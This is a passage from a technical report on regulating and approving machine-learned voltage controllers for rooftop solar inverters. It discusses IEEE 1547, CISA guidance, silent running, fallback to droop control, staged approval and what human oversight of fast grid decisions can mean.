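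IEEE 1547-2018, the interconnection standard behind the droop curves in the first section, applies to these inverters wherever a state or utility has adopted it. It lets an inverter hold a constant power factor or constant reactive power, follow a droop curve, or follow a curve that depends on its own active power. The grid operator chooses the mode and its settings. A neural network that replaced the curve inside the inverter would not match any of these modes, but a learned program could still work through them. It could send the inverter a new constant value every few minutes, but the inverter would then not respond to voltage between messages. It could instead choose the corner voltages of an ordinary droop curve, which the inverter would keep following between messages.

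Voluntary guidance covers AI more directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from seven countries in all, addresses equipment that controls physical processes. It advises owners to:

- ask first whether an established tool would meet the need;
- test on separate equipment before the live system, including tests with real hardware;
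- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI;
- require vendors to let the operator switch AI features off.

CISA encourages owners to use explainable models where possible, but says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for such equipment. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for that equipment.

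| Rule or guidance | Status at the end of 2026 | Explanation | Testing | Human override | Many small devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 | Users must be able to interpret the output | Required | Required | Must withstand faults from interaction with other systems |
| NERC standards | Binding on the transmission grid | None specific to learned control | None specific to learned control | Certified operators in charge | Local distribution excluded |
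| IEEE 1547-2018 | Binding where adopted | Not required | Each type of inverter | Grid operator chooses mode and settings | No test of a whole fleet |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Encouraged | Encouraged, in stages | Encouraged | Warns of cascading failure, sets no fleet test |

The last column is the weakest because CISA addresses the owner of a plant or network, who can decide what to install. On a distribution feeder, hundreds of customers make that decision separately.

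### Evidence files, sandboxes and compulsory reporting

The electricity industry has begun to write more specific requirements. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* is a plan for a standard evidence file on each important AI system, covering its purpose, data, limits, test results, monitoring and the events that should trigger a new assessment. Safeguards would become stricter as a system moves from giving advice to acting under supervision, then to acting alone. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, more than 25 organisations have joined, including NERC, large utilities and suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. The full set of tools is due in 2028.

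The plan for inverters is most useful where it separates the maker's evidence from the utility's. A maker can show that its product stays within a certain slope, but only the utility can show that the slope is safe on a particular feeder. In the two-inverter example from the section on guarantees, adding a third inverter lowered the safe slope from 7.6 to about 4.4, so the utility should reassess the feeder for each new connection, even when no software has changed.

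Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach for organisations considering AI. It matches the rigour of the assessment to the consequences of failure and lets an organisation stop after a first phase that examines the opportunity and the main risks. A utility would then not need to collect a full file on a load forecast that a person checks anyway.

RAND and CSIS both support sandboxes, where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. RAND wants regulators to create them and to make power companies report any use of AI in the electric system. CSIS also supports simulated copies of the grid and backup systems, but it worries more than RAND about slow adoption and wants promising tools to move beyond pilots. The difference is mainly one of emphasis, but it matters in practice when a sandbox trial goes well, because someone then has to decide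 how far the result applies outside the sandbox.

A trial of one company's controllers on one feeder cannot justify using them on every feeder with no limit on their share. In RAND's simulated game, performance worsened only after AI operators became numerous. Reporting would help, since a utility cannot cap the share of learned controllers on a feeder without knowing how many there are. But requiring only power companies to report would miss most rooftop inverters, which belong to customers. Makers or installers would have to report each device's control software, and report again when a remote update changes it. Companies may object to the cost and to disclosing commercial secrets, though a register could record a controller's type and version without revealing how it works.

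### Advice and silent running

In the advisory stage, a learned controller proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. This suits line switching, where an operator may have minutes or hours, but inverter settings change too quickly for a person to approve each one. The controller can instead recommend new droop curves every few hours for an engineer to review, and the inverters can then follow the approved curves on their own.

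In silent running, the existing controller stays in charge while the learned controller receives the same live readings and a computer records what it would have done. This exposes the learned controller to real sensor faults and weather at no risk to customers. A year of silent running on the 322-bus network would probably have revealed the strange winter-day settings, if the engineers had looked for unnecessary actions as well as broken limits.

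However, the recorded voltages result from the existing controller's actions, and this can hide a fault completely. The two decision trees described earlier together made the midday voltage swing between 1.057 and 1.039. If both inverters instead follow the droop curve from the first section, the voltage settles at about 1.043. Trees running in the background would then receive a reading of 1.043 all through midday, below the 1.05 at which they start to absorb, so they would record no action and the oscillation would begin only when they took control.

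Engineers can partly make up for this by replaying the recorded loads and sunshine in a simulator with the learned controller operating the grid. The replay would expose the two trees at once, but its accuracy depends on the feeder model.

### A limited action range and a return to droop

Limiting a learned controller's actions can reduce the damage from its mistakes once it acts on the grid. The limit has to account for the whole fleet. On the two-bus line, an inverter that wrongly injects 0.08 raises the voltage by 0.0024. Twenty inverters making the same mistake at the same bus raise it by 0.048, from nominal almost to the voltage limit of 1.05.

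A better arrangement keeps droop control running underneath and lets the learned controller add a small correction:

q = φ(v) + δ, with δ between −0.08 and 0.08.

Here φ is the droop curve and δ is the learned correction. If all twenty inverters now add 0.08 by mistake, their droop curves respond to the rising voltage and cancel about half of the error. The voltage settles at 1.024 instead of 1.048, as long as the inverters adjust gradually enough for the droop response to be stable. However, the learned controller can improve on droop only within this narrow range. The inner droop loop proposed by Wang and colleagues would provide the same kind of protection.

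The alternative is to give the learned controller full range and switch to droop automatically when something goes wrong. The choice of fallback matters. Suppose a program has set the inverter in the midday example to absorb 0.23, and then the data link fails. The table shows the voltage that evening, when the panels produce no power.

| What the inverter does after the link fails | Reactive power | Evening voltage |
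|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last setting | −0.23 | 0.936 |
| Goes idle | 0 | 0.943 |
| Returns to droop control | +0.30 | 0.952 |

Only droop control brings the voltage back within limits. A stop button that only switches the controller off would not be enough in the evening or at midday. At midday, an idle inverter leaves the voltage at 1.057 per unit.

The trigger needs as much care as the fallback. A voltage limit would not have detected the winter-day behaviour, which broke no limit. A second trigger could compare the learned setting with the droop setting and switch over when the learned controller uses much more reactive power without improving the voltage. The inverter should also stay in droop control until an engineer has found the cause. Otherwise, the learned controller may resume once the voltage recovers under droop, and the same fault may return a few minutes later.

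Droop control can also fail, as it did on the Danish feeder, where it left the battery's voltage too high. A utility that relies on it as a fallback therefore has to check that it works on the feeder where it will be used, with every inverter switched over at once. Safety shields, which correct individual actions, could reduce how often inverters switch to droop control, but they depend on a model of the feeder.

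### An illustrative approval in stages

The table gives a hypothetical procedure for approving a learned controller for a feeder with 40 solar inverters. Droop control is available as a fallback from the fourth stage on.

| Stage | Condition for moving on | A failure it could catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation with hidden disturbances | Does at least as well as tuned droop control, or feedback optimisation if it receives the same readings, without needless adjustments | Harmful action on a quiet winter day | An error in the feeder model |
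| 2. Calculated limit on how steeply the fleet responds | Stable with a margin for errors in line data and for backup supply | Two sound controllers that oscillate together | A stable controller that holds the wrong voltage |
| 3. Real inverters connected to a simulated feeder | Works with delays and lost messages | An inverter that applies a setting too late | Behaviour of the real lines and loads |
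| 4. Silent running for a year | Engineers can account for every large departure from droop control | A response to a stuck voltmeter | The effect of the controller's own actions |
| 5. Small corrections on four inverters | No more violations than on comparable days under droop control | A correction in the wrong direction | Trouble that appears only at a high share |
| 6. Ten, then 20, then 40 inverters, with a wider range | Results hold at each share and after a forced return to droop | Inverters that overcorrect together | An event too rare to occur in the trial |
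| 7. Normal service with monitoring | New assessment after a change to software, lines or connected devices | Gradual loss of accuracy | The first sudden failure of an unforeseen kind |

Stage 2 is the hardest stage to apply to an ordinary neural network with many inputs. A maker that had built a slope limit into its controller could pass with a short calculation. Other makers would have to formally verify the whole fleet, which may not be feasible, or keep the learned correction small permanently. This gives makers a reason to choose designs that engineers can check, without banning other designs.

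Explanations would help most in stage 4. When engineers find a large departure from the rule, they need to know whether it is an improvement, and a readable policy could help them find out faster. They should still check by running the case without the departure, since a plausible explanation may be wrong.

No practical trial can show that serious failures are very rare. Collecting the roughly 1,100 days without a serious failure calculated earlier would take three years on one feeder. A trial on a hundred similar feeders would reach the same number of feeder-days in 11 days, but all in the same season and probably in similar weather. For rare events, the argument for deployment therefore has to rely more on the calculated limits and the tested fallback than on the trial record.

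Retraining complicates approval. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* recommends updating the agent's training daily, but stage 4 alone takes a year. If every update counted as a new controller, none would ever be approved. A utility could freeze the policy between yearly reviews and accept some loss of performance. Alternatively, it could approve the training procedure, run the first two stages automatically on each update, and return to silent running whenever the new version's settings differ from the old one's by more than a fixed amount. The second option is reasonable only if the limits from stage 2 hold for every version that training can produce.

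The effort this procedure requires would be hard to justify for a 1% reduction in line losses. It makes more sense where conventional methods with the same information leave a real problem unsolved, or where one approval can cover many similar feeders, with stages 2 and 4 checked separately for each feeder.

### Whether a person can supervise fast decisions

If each of the 766 inverters on the Arizona feeder from the first section updated every ten seconds, they would produce nearly 4,600 settings a minute, too many for any operator to read, let alone judge. CISA warns that with AI in active control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. In the Iberian blackout, the last of the generation losses described earlier came only about 20 seconds after the transformer trip near Granada.

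An operator could watch for alarms instead, but even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a program checks each of 38 inverters every three minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. It would raise about 18 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, only about one alarm in 550 is real, and an operator will soon learn to ignore them. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the rate of real events. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually.

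A person can supervise slower decisions. Engineers can set limits on the controllers' actions, choose the triggers for a return to droop, approve updates and decide how many learned devices a feeder may have. An operator can notice a pattern that develops over hours, such as voltages drifting towards the lower limit on a mild day, and order the return to droop. Faults that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and the operator then confirms that it worked.

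This division changes what "human oversight" should mean in a rule for inverters. A requirement that a person be able to stop the system is easy to meet and, by itself, provides little protection. A regulator could instead ask the utility to demonstrate the stop by cutting the data link on a sunny afternoon and again after dark, letting every inverter return to droop control, and recording how long the voltages take to settle. Regular drills would also keep operators in practice.
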